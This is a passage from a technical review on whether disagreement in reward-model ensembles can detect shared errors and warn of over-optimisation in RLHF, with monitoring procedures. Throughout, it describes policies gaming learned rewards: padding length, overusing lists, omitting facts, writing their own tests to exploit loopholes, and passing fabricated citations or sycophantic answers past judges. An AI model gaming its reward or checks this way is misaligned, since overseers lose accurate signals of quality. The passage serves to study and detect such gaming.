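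This is a weak relationship, though the figure somewhat understates it. Uncertainty predicts the typical size of an error, but any single error can be small by luck. If errors are normally distributed and their true standard deviation varies between answers by a typical factor of 1.6, even the exact standard deviation for each answer would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the size of the actual errors. A developer who averages variance over a thousand answers cares about the typical size of the errors, so a modest correlation for individual answers could still be useful.

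Averaging 42 members leaves very little member-specific error, so most of the error that remains must be common to reward models built this way. Disagreement still correlates with that remaining error, which suggests that member-specific and shared error tend to be large on the same pairs. But the experiment used one task, models with at most about 1.3 billion parameters, and summaries that no policy had optimised against the ensemble. Optimisation favours answers that score high without being good, so the correlation could be weaker on those answers.

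If disagreement showed where a reward model lacked knowledge, labels for the disputed pairs should improve it more than labels for random pairs. Gleave and Irving used a 417-million-parameter model to select 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000. Choosing the pairs with the highest variance gave no significant advantage over choosing at random, and neither did two other selection methods. They suspect this is because the ensemble members share a pretrained model, and note that an earlier study by Paul Christiano and colleagues, on simulated robots and Atari games, found that using disagreement made labels more useful in about three quarters of tasks. Reward models for such tasks are normally trained from scratch, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the tasks differ in many other ways.

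In a related 2026 pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by DPO on prompts where their judges disagreed most, and compared it with a policy trained on random prompts. A held-out judge scored the first policy 0.023 higher on average over three seeds, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three seeds are too few to show whether choosing prompts by disagreement helps.

### Flaws that every member rewards

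Eisenstein and colleagues looked directly for shared errors in trained policies. They searched the policies' answers for features that had become far more common than in either the original policy's answers or the preference data. They then trained policies against each member of a pretrain ensemble, and against the ensemble's average, and tracked these features.

| Task | Before training or in the preference data | After training |
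|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | About 8% of answers use a list format | About 50% with the ensemble and with three of its members |
| Reddit summaries | Preferred summaries slightly longer than rejected ones | Length doubles with the ensemble and grows with every member |
| Reddit summaries | Slight preference for copying from the post | Longest stretch of text in common with the post doubles |
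| News summaries | Summaries include numbers from the article | Shorter summaries with far fewer numbers, with every member |

The shared errors on summaries and on lists seem to have different sources. In the Reddit data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, so every member could correctly learn that preference and extend it too far. Lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the members must have learned to favor them some other way, perhaps from something that often accompanies lists or from the kind of text they all saw in pretraining. The members had different pretraining seeds but the same architecture and source of text.

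The news task, in which the reward models judged whether a summary was consistent with its article, shows how a sensible reward can produce the same result. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so leaving out numbers is an easy way to score well. All the members could give such summaries equally high scores without any of them making an unusual mistake.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. Policy training can produce answers for which every member of the ensemble extrapolates in the same wrong direction, so unfamiliar answers may not always cause disagreement.

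However, the experiment didn't measure how the members' variance changed on these features. The list-format result suggests some disagreement, because only three of the members drove the proportion up to about 50%. On the Reddit task, the same team found that rank correlations between reward models fell during training. Members can therefore increasingly disagree about the answers in general while agreeing that they should be longer. Variance would rise in such a run, and a warning based on it would be correct, but penalising the variance wouldn't remove the shared preference for length.

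The gold reward model can also share the proxy's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues first judged their policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences as the proxy. They found more reward hacking when they instead used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those preferences. A gold model trained on the same data as the proxy may give high scores to the same flaws, so experiments that rely on one probably understate shared error.

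### The effective number of judges

One way to express the amount of shared error is to ask how many fully independent judges would produce an average just as accurate. If the members' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The effective number of members equals the ensemble size k when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. As members are added, it approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between members' errors, so with a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of any size is worth at most two independent members. The effective numbers for the two ensembles in the first table of this section are 1.08 and 5.

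Afrin and Shihab estimated this number for four public reward models from three model families, two of them small DeBERTa models, one based on Gemma 2B and one based on Mistral 7B. Together, the four were equivalent to 1.56 independent judges on answers from one small generator and 1.49 on answers from another. A value of 1.5 implies an average correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation adding more similar judges would never raise the value above 1.8. The paper also cites a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine frontier models from seven families provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes, so models from different developers can evidently make many of the same mistakes.

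The estimate of 1.5 is probably too low, and Afrin and Shihab show why. They measured each judge's error by subtracting the score of a held-out reward model based on Llama 3. Any mistake in that score enters all four measured errors, so it looks like an error the judges share. If the held-out model's noise has variance τ², the measured error variance of the average rises by τ², while disagreement doesn't change. For the first generator, a noise variance of 0.5 would make the true effective number about 2.0 instead of 1.56.

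Using two outside measures of quality can remove this bias. If their errors are independent, the covariance between the two sets of measured errors contains only the judges' own error. In a simulation with a true value of 0.625, one noisy measure gave estimates as high as 1.626, while two together gave 0.623. In practice, though, two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of them must be a poor measure of quality on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a learned reward.

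The mathematics test described earlier avoids this difficulty because a program could check each answer. The team formed every possible panel from the five judges. Averaging slightly improved the choices. The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also clearly reduced overstatement. The full panel overstated the quality of its choice by 0.107 less than single judges did, and its advantage over the best single judge was almost the same.

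More elaborate ways of combining the scores added little. The counts below follow from the reported rates on the 120 test problems, of which 44 had at least one correct answer to choose from:

| Rule | Problems on which it chose a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Plain average | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Average minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 13 |
| Weights based on the covariance of errors | 13 |

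Solving one extra problem is no evidence of an advantage, and the paper finds that no rule differs significantly from the plain average. Even the best rules missed most of the problems they could have solved. If disagreement were the main cause, subtracting the standard deviation should have recovered some of these problems. It recovered at most one, which suggests that the judges often preferred the same wrong answers. But the generator was very weak, and a policy in training could find errors in the judges that none of the generator's answers would reveal.

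Measuring shared error well enough to guarantee anything would take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derive a statistical limit on how much best-of-n can exploit an ensemble, using pairs of answers with known quality. With the 80 pairs in their test, the limit was too loose to rule anything out in any of the 855 settings. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

### Ensembles that converge on a shared bias

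Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about very large ensembles. Suppose each of the k members comes from an independent run of the same training process, and let r* be the average score over all the reward models this process could produce. As k grows, the policy trained on the ensemble's average score approaches the policy trained on r*. The expected difference in gold reward between the two policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many members.

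If r* equals the gold reward, the ensemble approaches the best result training could give, but if r* is biased, a larger ensemble only reproduces the bias more accurately. The paper offers this as an explanation for the hacks that survived in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

The theorem describes the idealised policy, and the paper reports no experiments with ensembles. The theorem's guarantee is weak in practice because the constant in front of 1/√k can grow exponentially as the KL penalty falls. For scores between −3 and 3 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the worst-case constant is around 10²⁷. The theorem therefore identifies the limit that a growing ensemble approaches, but not how many members it takes to get close.

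As the number of ensemble members, k, grows, the variance within the ensemble settles at the variance between training runs, which is generally not zero. Meanwhile, the policy stops depending on which runs the developer used. The variance can therefore be stable and substantial even when the policy would gain nothing from more members of the same kind.

### Evidence from learned world models

Robotics researchers have also tested whether disagreement within an ensemble signals unreliable predictions. They train an ensemble of world models to predict what will happen after each action, and a planner uses the predictions to choose actions without trying them all in reality. The planner avoids plans on which the models disagree. A simulator can provide the true outcome, so the test doesn't need a gold reward model.

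*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared a widely used world model's predictions over 50 steps with the simulator's results on four simulated movement tasks. When the model started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement among five predictors was high at first but quickly fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept accumulating. The model also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions.

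The paper's explanation is that imagined sequences drift towards situations that were common in the training data, where the predictors agree, even when the real system would not go there. Berger and colleagues describe the evidence for this drift as qualitative, but their measurements clearly show that disagreement diverges from accumulated error.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, did not find the same drift in a different kind of world model, which predicts how a robot will push a T-shaped block. Disagreement among three predictors kept rising over 50 imagined steps, but it became a much less reliable sign of which predictions were wrong. Its rank correlation with error fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 after 15.

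Pooling all the steps made disagreement look more informative than it was, because both disagreement and error grew with time. The step count ranked the errors just as well. Similarly, if variance and over-optimisation both increase during policy training, they will be correlated across checkpoints even if neither helps predict the other once training time is accounted for. Comparing answers from the same checkpoint is a fairer test.

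Khan and Šiljak also changed the simulated world. Making the floor slippery raised the prediction error to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. Changing the lighting, which doesn't affect how the block moves, raised disagreement to 1.13 times. To find out why, they replaced the earlier video frames with copies of the current one, removing all information about the block's motion. The predictions hardly changed, so the predictors had not been using the motion. The effects of a slippery floor show up only in the motion, so they could not cause the predictors to disagree.

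Reward models could have the same weakness. Suppose an answer cites a court case, and none of the ensemble members can check whether the case exists. They may all give an invented citation the same high score as a real one, with little variance between their scores. Training more members with different seeds would not help, because the new members would lack the same information.

The comparison has limits. A world model feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors accumulate, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately. The slippery floor also changed which predictions were correct while leaving the inputs fairly familiar. In policy training, people's preferences stay the same while the answers become unfamiliar. Khan and Šiljak's ensemble did respond to unfamiliar inputs, with disagreement rising by about a quarter when they substituted frames from another scene. Reward-model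 ensembles should therefore do better than the slippery-floor result suggests, at least when the flaw makes an answer look unusual. The study also covers only one task, and its three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model.

### The case for taking disagreement seriously

The disagreement is still meaningful. Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward models differed even though they shared one network and each had only a final layer of 2,048 weights of its own. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the differences reflect what the models learned about preferences rather than superficial noise, but they don't show that the scores the models disagree on are the wrong ones.

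Better evidence comes from averaging the members' rewards. If all the error were shared, an average would be no more reliable than a single member. Eisenstein and colleagues compared best-of-n summaries chosen by their largest reward models with summaries from the original policy, with the larger T5 model as judge. Summaries chosen by single reward models won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for fine-tune ensembles and 90% for pretrain ensembles. Under PPO, the gold reward fell in many runs with single models and fine-tune ensembles, but with pretrain ensembles it fell only when the members were the smallest models. Coste and colleagues also found less over-optimisation with ensembles. Policies must therefore have been exploiting member-specific error, which is the kind that disagreement can detect.

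How much of the error is member-specific depends on how the developer built the ensemble. In a fine-tune ensemble, a mistake inherited from the pretrained model is shared by definition. Give each member its own pretrained model, and the same kind of mistake becomes member-specific. Suppose that a fine-tune ensemble of five has a shared variance of 1 and a member-specific variance of 0.1, and that 0.6 of the shared variance comes from the pretrained model. Separate pretraining would change the figures as follows:

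| Ensemble | Shared variance | Member-specific variance | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pretrained model | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| Five pretrained models | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Disagreement rises sevenfold while the error variance falls by almost half. More disagreement is a good sign when it comes from a more diverse ensemble, but may be a bad one when it comes from a change in the policy. A developer should therefore draw no conclusion from a rise in variance that follows a change of ensemble.

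Separate pretraining appears to have a large effect, judging by the best-of-64 scores from Eisenstein and colleagues. A developer who checked the chosen summaries only with models that shared the pretraining seed of the model that chose them would have seen less than half of the gap found using models with other seeds.

Developers can make small scoring heads more diverse with little extra computation, but this makes the heads' disagreement harder to interpret. *RewardUQ* penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. Where the preference comparisons provide little information, the heads stay near their different starting points and keep disagreeing, as intended. But the amount of disagreement then depends partly on how widely the developer spread the starting weights, which is unrelated to the size of the error.

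Diversity also has little effect when one simple strategy earns a high score from every member. On the news task, where short summaries scored well with all of them, Eisenstein and colleagues found only small gains from ensembles and little difference between pretrain and fine-tune ensembles. Separate pretraining can't remove a bias in the labels either. If the annotators tended to prefer confident answers, correct or not, every member trained on their choices would learn that preference, and more labels from the same annotators would strengthen the members' agreement on it.

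## Whether variance can warn of over-optimisation in time

The variance is useful as a warning only if it crosses a threshold before the gold reward peaks, and the developer has to set that threshold before the run starts. In a finished run it is easy to find a level that the variance crossed just before the peak, but that level may not predict the peak in the next run. The variance should also rarely cross the threshold in healthy runs, where the gold reward is still rising when training ends.

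Four measures describe how well an alarm does this:

- Lead time is the step at which the gold reward peaks minus the step at which the alarm goes off. A late alarm has a negative lead time.
- Recall is the share of over-optimised runs in which the alarm comes before the peak.
- Precision is the share of all alarms that come before a peak.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that set off the alarm.

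The table shows six invented runs of 1,000 steps each, with two possible thresholds.

| Invented run | Gold reward peaks | Variance reaches twice its starting value | Variance reaches four times its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 600 | Step 200 | Step 550 |
| 2 | Step 800 | Step 250 | Step 700 |
| 3 | Step 500 | Step 200 | Step 650 |
| 4 | No peak | Step 150 | Step 500 |
| 5 | No peak | Step 250 | Never |
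| 6 | No peak | Step 200 | Step 900 |

With the lower threshold, the alarm goes off 300 to 550 steps before every peak, so recall is 100%. But it also goes off in every healthy run, so precision is 50%, the share of runs that over-optimise. A rule that stopped every run at step 200 would do equally well without any reward models. The higher threshold catches two of the three peaks and goes off in two of the three healthy runs, with a precision of 40%. The variance rises in much the same way in both kinds of run, so no threshold can separate them.

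A longer lead time is not always better, because a developer who stopped run 2 at the first alarm would lose 550 steps of real improvement.

Showing that false alarms are rare also takes many runs. If ten healthy runs produce no alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Few research groups can afford ten PPO runs for each setting, let alone gold scores for them.

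### Comparing the alarm with a clock

Any signal that rises during training should have to predict over-optimisation better than elapsed time alone. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) showed why in *EgoOddball*, which tested detectors that monitor a robot and raise an alarm if it seems likely to fail. Recordings of successful attempts ended at the moment of success, while failed attempts could run on to a time limit, so a long attempt was probably a failure. The team compared a published detector with a counter that used no sensor data and raised an alarm after a set number of steps. They scored both by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. The counter came close to the detector or beat it on four of five tasks, and on one of those four it scored 0.971 against the detector's 0.712.

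The counter had less of an advantage on a score that gave credit for early alarms, and it never significantly beat the detector on that score. Li and colleagues also compared only the attempts still running at a given step, all of which a counter must score the same. In that comparison, the detector beat chance on some tasks, but never on the one where the counter had scored 0.971.

KL divergence is the obvious measure of how far policy training has progressed. In the one-feature example, the expected variance under mean optimisation is s²(1 + 2KL), so an alarm at three times the starting variance is equivalent to an alarm at a KL divergence of 1 nat, which the developer could have set without an ensemble. Variance adds information only if it differs between runs at the same KL divergence and the runs with higher variance reach their peak true reward sooner.

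Coste and colleagues' measurements give some reason to doubt alarms based on growth in the ensemble's variance. It grew about 2.5-fold with noisy labels and almost threefold with clean ones, so an alarm set at 2.7 times the starting value would probably have gone off only with the clean labels.

A detector that accurately identifies a problem once it is present may still give no advance notice. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports lead times for a different problem, in which fine-tuning causes a model to give misaligned answers. It set the danger point at a misalignment rate of 6%, and its predictor had a false-positive rate of only 2.0% across checkpoints. In the 24 runs where both the true and the predicted rate crossed 6%, the predicted rate crossed earlier in four, later in four and at the same step in 16, for a median lead time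 of zero.

### The detection curves

In early 2024, Zhai and colleagues published the most direct evidence on whether variance can warn of over-optimisation. They trained one policy against an ordinary ensemble of low-rank adapters and another against an ensemble whose adapters were trained to differ from one another, then plotted each ensemble's uncertainty against the policy's KL divergence.

With the ordinary adapters, uncertainty rose quickly between 0 and 50 on the team's KL scale. After that, it hardly distinguished answers with high gold rewards from those of over-optimised policies, which lay at roughly 50 to 100. With the diverse adapters, uncertainty rose gradually as optimisation went on, which the team took as a sign that the diverse ensemble was better at detecting unfamiliar answers.

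The shape of the first curve makes it hard to choose a threshold. A threshold on the steep part would trigger the alarm long before over-optimisation begins. On the flat part, a small error in measuring the uncertainty could greatly change the KL at which the alarm triggers. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rises gradually, which avoids both problems, so it is the better starting point for an alarm.

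But a gradual rise in variance could simply reflect how long training has run, rather than over-optimisation. The curves include no healthy runs for comparison, and Zhai and colleagues did not fix a threshold in advance or report any lead times. Each ensemble also scored only the policy it had trained, so part of the difference between the ensembles could come from the policies' answers. Scoring one set of saved answers with both ensembles would have been a cleaner test.

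No later study appears to have measured the lead time or false-alarm rate of ensemble variance during policy training. This is surprising, because the idea is widely known and the experiment is not complicated. For now, claims that variance gives early warning are supported only by arguments that it should.

### Held-out evaluations

Other detectors use information that the ensemble's scores don't contain. The simplest is a held-out evaluation, such as a benchmark or a win rate, repeated during training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, stop a training job after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score and keep the best checkpoint. They tested the rule on a simulated computing cluster where most jobs were RLHF runs, and where 60% of those runs eventually over-optimised:

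| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in the evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss has levelled off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RLHF job at a fixed point | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

Recall here counts late alarms as successes. The last rule is the useless alarm from the invented table. It has full recall, and its precision is close to the share of runs that over-optimise. Its false-positive rate is below 100% only because the calculation includes healthy jobs of other kinds, which it never stops. If the calculation included only healthy RLHF jobs, the evaluation rule's false-positive rate would rise to about 2.3%, which is still low.

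These figures come entirely from simulated training curves. The simulator was built so that the evaluation score of every over-optimised run peaked and then fell, while the score of every healthy RLHF run rose, apart from noise. A rule that looks for falling scores could hardly fail on such curves. Precision still dropped to 81% and recall to 70% with the noisiest evaluations the team tried. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on real training records.

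The rule also can't give early warning, because it triggers only after quality has fallen. With an evaluation after every 15% of the run, the second evaluation to follow a peak comes 15 to 30% of the run later. Evaluating every 5% raised the computation saved from 9.9% to 24.1% of the planned total. A late alarm wastes computing time but doesn't necessarily reduce quality, since the developer can return to the best saved checkpoint. Early warning therefore matters less where a trustworthy evaluation exists. Variance would be most useful where evaluations are expensive or cover too little of the task.

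### Rewritten answers

Akter, Shihab and Sharma look for answers that score well because of their form. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026), they rewrite each answer in two ways and score it again. One set of rewrites changes the format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and keeps the meaning. The other paraphrases the content and keeps the format. If F is the average loss of score when the format changes and C is the average loss when the content changes, the test statistic is

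G = F/(F + C + ε)

where ε is a small constant. A value above 0.6 counts as gaming. In the paper's example of a legitimate answer, F is 0.08 and C is 0.15, so G is about 0.35. In its example of format exploitation, F is 0.31 and C is −0.12, which gives 1.63, although the paper says that G lies between 0 and 1. Had paraphrasing raised the score by a little more than 0.31, G would have been negative and the test would have passed an obvious case of gaming.

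The method can detect some errors that all members of an ensemble share, which disagreement can't reveal. If every member overrates lists, turning the lists into paragraphs lowers every score, even though the members agree before and after. The method is much weaker when the flaw is in the content. It caught 76% of gaming that depended on format, but only 18% of fabricated citations, 14% of confident hallucinations and 12% of sycophantic agreement.

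Akter and colleagues also come closest to providing a later test of ensemble disagreement. On 1,200 answer pairs labelled by people, they compared detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Disagreement within a reward-model ensemble scored 0.687. A length-only detector scored 0.534, and their full system, which combines the rewriting test with two other detectors, scored 0.734. About 17% of the cases were gaming, so a detector that flagged every case would score 0.29. Disagreement therefore seems to help identify answers that game the judge.

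It's less clear what the 0.687 figure measures, because an appendix gives it for "judge ensembling" and lists disagreement between judges separately at 0.66. Either way, the test classifies individual cases, so it doesn't show whether disagreement would have crossed a threshold before quality peaked.

For their own system, they report a median lead time of three checkpoints out of ten, measured from the alarm to the point where people prefer the policy's answers less than half the time. Quality may have peaked well before then. On the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, for instance, a policy whose gold reward peaks at 2 nats stays above its starting level until 8 nats. An alarm at 5 nats would therefore be early by their definition but late by the one used here.

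The reported alarms, at checkpoints 3 and 4, came from a fall in the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. But the protocol reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration and allows no alarms during them. The paper also says that monitoring needs no further labels after calibration, but the correlation requires human scores at each checkpoint, and a developer who had those scores could use them to measure quality directly.

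### Forecasts and hidden states

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict before training begins when a policy will start exploiting loopholes. They trained policies to solve programming problems in environments with known loopholes, such as letting the model write the tests for its own code. The onset they tried to predict was the first training step at which at least half of the policy's answers exploit a loophole.

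For each problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the policy solves it, exploits the loophole or does something else. At each step it draws a batch of outcomes and updates the probabilities for all the problems, using effects learned from earlier training runs. The team fitted it on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset of exploitation for eight new set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the set-ups was 0.85.

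Five real runs of each new set-up predicted the median of five further runs less well, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. So the onset must vary considerably between runs that differ only by chance, and an alarm threshold that worked in one run may come too late in another run of the same set-up. The starting rate of exploitation did not determine the onset either, since some policies that exploited the loophole more often at first took longer to be dominated by it. Forecasts of ensemble variance based on the starting policy's answers could fail in a similar way.

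In these tasks, a program could label each answer as correct or as an exploit, whereas a developer doing ordinary RLHF with a learned reward usually has no such labels. The 50% threshold for onset is also late, since answer quality could peak well before then.

Some detectors use a network's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a classifier on two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on harmless data and the other entirely on examples of reward hacking. It then applies the classifier to versions fine-tuned on mixtures in which 5 to 90% of the examples show hacking. This tests whether the classifier still works on models trained on a smaller share of hacking examples, but in a live training run the policy may discover a hack that resembles none of them.

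The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an alternative, the Cluster Separation Index, which identifies answers whose internal representations are extreme outliers. It doesn't need a list of hacks, but like ensemble variance, it depends on bad answers looking unusual. In the comparison by Akter and colleagues, a detector trained on hidden states had an F1 of 0.651, slightly below ensemble disagreement, so access to the network's internals doesn't guarantee better detection.

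| Signal | What it needs that variance does not | Setting of the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out evaluation | Repeated evaluations that follow real quality | Simulated training jobs |
| Rewritten answers | Ten rewrites per answer, checks that they keep the meaning, and human labels for calibration | Language models trained against fixed judges |
| Forecast before training | Earlier training runs, with every answer labelled as a hack or not | Programming problems with known loopholes |
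| Classifier on hidden states | Access to the network's activations and examples of hacking | Models fine-tuned on known mixtures |

### Members held out of the objective

A developer who penalises variance during training can't also use it as an independent sign of over-optimisation. The penalty rewards the policy for finding answers on which these particular members agree, and they will agree on some of those answers only by chance.

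Measured variance can fall sharply by luck alone. Suppose five members have independent, normally distributed errors, with the same true variance for every answer. The lowest measured variance among 64 answers will average only about 8% of the true value. If the policy learns to write that answer, the variance will appear to have fallen by more than 90%, but five new members scoring the same answer would, on average, show no fall. In practice, each member makes similar errors on similar answers, so the policy can learn what these five members happen to agree about and repeat it across many prompts.

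The remedy is to train at least one extra member and keep its score out of the objective. In the notation used earlier, the average of the k training members is q + c + ū and the held-out member's score is q + c + u_h. The gap between them is ū − u_h, because the gold reward q and the shared error c cancel. If the policy trains on the average, and the member-specific errors are independent of each other and of everything else, the covariance rule gives

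d(average gap)/dη = Cov(ū − u_h, q + c + ū) = Var(u)/k

This is exactly the rate at which member-specific error inflates the average score. With five members and a member-specific variance of 1, the gap grows by 0.2 for each unit of η. Variance within the ensemble may not reveal this inflation at all, because it need not rise when the errors are normally distributed and equally large for every answer.

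Because c cancels, the gap does not measure shared error. For an ensemble with a shared variance of 1 and a member-specific variance of 0.1, the average score's overstatement grows at a rate of 1.02 and the gap at 0.02. A held-out member with its own pretraining, or better still its own preference data, would make some of the shared error visible in the gap. Afrin and Shihab advise using outside measures that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a held-out judge, instead of two closely related language models. They also point out that a guarantee based on earlier calibration holds only if the calibration remains accurate during the search, which adapts to the scores it has already received.

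The extra computation is moderate because the held-out member scores answers only at checkpoints, while the training members score every answer in the run. But the developer has to keep its scores out of any decision that shapes the policy. If the developer used them to choose each checkpoint, they would gradually become another training signal.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether such a gap can warn of over-optimisation, using a fixed threshold and comparing against runs that did not over-optimise. The calculation above supports monitoring the gap but doesn't determine what the threshold should be.

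### A monitoring procedure

The evidence supports using variance as a reason to look more closely, at a level the developer has calibrated on earlier runs. A reasonable procedure would have seven steps:

1. **Fix the prompts.** Set aside several hundred prompts that represent the intended use and keep them out of policy training. Use the same prompts and sampling settings at every checkpoint, so that a change in variance reflects the policy.
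2. **Prepare the scores.** Centre and scale every member's scores, using a fixed set of answers from the original policy.
3. **Measure a baseline.** Generate fresh answers with the original policy a few times and record how much the average variance and the held-out gap move by chance. Keep the full distribution too, because a small group of highly disputed answers can grow while the average barely changes.
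4. **Set the threshold.** Use earlier runs that include gold scores or human judgements. Choose the threshold on some of those runs and measure its performance on the others. In the robot study, choosing a detector's settings on separate data lowered its time-weighted score by 0.04 on average and by 0.15 on one task.
5. **Compare at equal KL.** Plot the variance against the KL divergence, estimated in the same way every time, alongside the earlier runs. An increase that matches healthy runs at the same KL divergence is not a reason to stop.
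6. **Check quality on a schedule.** Ask people to compare the current answers with those from an earlier checkpoint, whether or not the alarm has gone off. Shared errors may never set it off.
7. **Save checkpoints.** Record the variance, the held-out gap and the outside judgement for each one, so that the run can help to set the next threshold.

The threshold in step 4 has to allow for repeated checks. If noise alone has a 2.5% chance of setting off the alarm at each checkpoint, and the checks are independent, a run with 20 checkpoints has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two crossings in a row would reduce this risk but delay the alarm.

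The human checks in step 6 are the most expensive part. A developer needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, that people prefer one checkpoint's answers 55% of the time. Detecting a 60% preference takes about 200. The developer will therefore miss small declines unless the checks are few and large. Comparing with a recent checkpoint is important because a policy can be past its peak and still easily beat the original.

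KL divergence is also an imperfect basis for comparison. According to the survey, a policy can adopt a rare feature, such as a sycophantic tone, with little effect on the overall divergence. The developer should therefore also track obvious features such as length, lists and refusals, which can reveal a change that all the ensemble members reward.

A developer without earlier runs can still record the variance but has no basis for setting a threshold. The developer would do better to treat the first run as calibration and use outside checks to decide when to stop it.

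### Responding to an alarm

When variance raises an alarm, the developer should first have people compare the current answers with those from the last good checkpoint. If they prefer the current answers, the ensemble members may be disagreeing about the size of a real improvement, and training can continue. If they prefer the earlier ones, the developer can return to that checkpoint and either stop there or resume with a stronger penalty on KL divergence or variance.

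The developer can also collect new comparisons between the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues tested several ways of doing this over four rounds, with a 410-million-parameter policy and mostly 70-million-parameter reward models. In each round they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original checkpoint. After the first round, the gold reward fell below zero at KL divergences beyond about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at those divergences with every way of combining the comparisons. Most of the methods improved little after the third round.

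When training continued from the latest policy, the policies over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights did better on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most still did not recover. These results are the best argument for an early warning, because a developer who wants to build on the current policy needs to stop before over-optimisation damages it. If the developer restarts from the original policy anyway, a late warning mainly wastes computation.

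Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds into an ensemble. With 70-million-parameter models, optimising the ensemble's average was not significantly better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, optimising either the average or the worst case improved results substantially and came close to pooling the data. The members learned from different policies' answers, so their disagreement partly reflects what each round covered and isn't comparable with the variance of an ensemble trained on one dataset.

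Retraining therefore calls for a new baseline, and it also tests whether the alarm came from a lack of data. If the members disagreed because they had seen too few answers like the current ones, the new comparisons should bring their scores on similar answers closer together. If the disagreement persists after many new labels, noisy labels or unstable training is a more likely cause. A fall in disagreement is weaker evidence, because biased labels could have taught all the members the same mistake.

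In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's hidden states into the reward model and update its scoring layers at every training step, without new labels. On a standard test of chat answers, this raised the policy's win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over the same training method with an ordinary reward model. But each update trains the reward model to prefer the answer it already scored highest in a group over the one it scored lowest, so if the top answer is overrated, the update strengthens the error. The method may help a reward model keep up with a changing policy, but after a warning that the reward itself may be wrong, a developer needs labels from a source other than the reward model.
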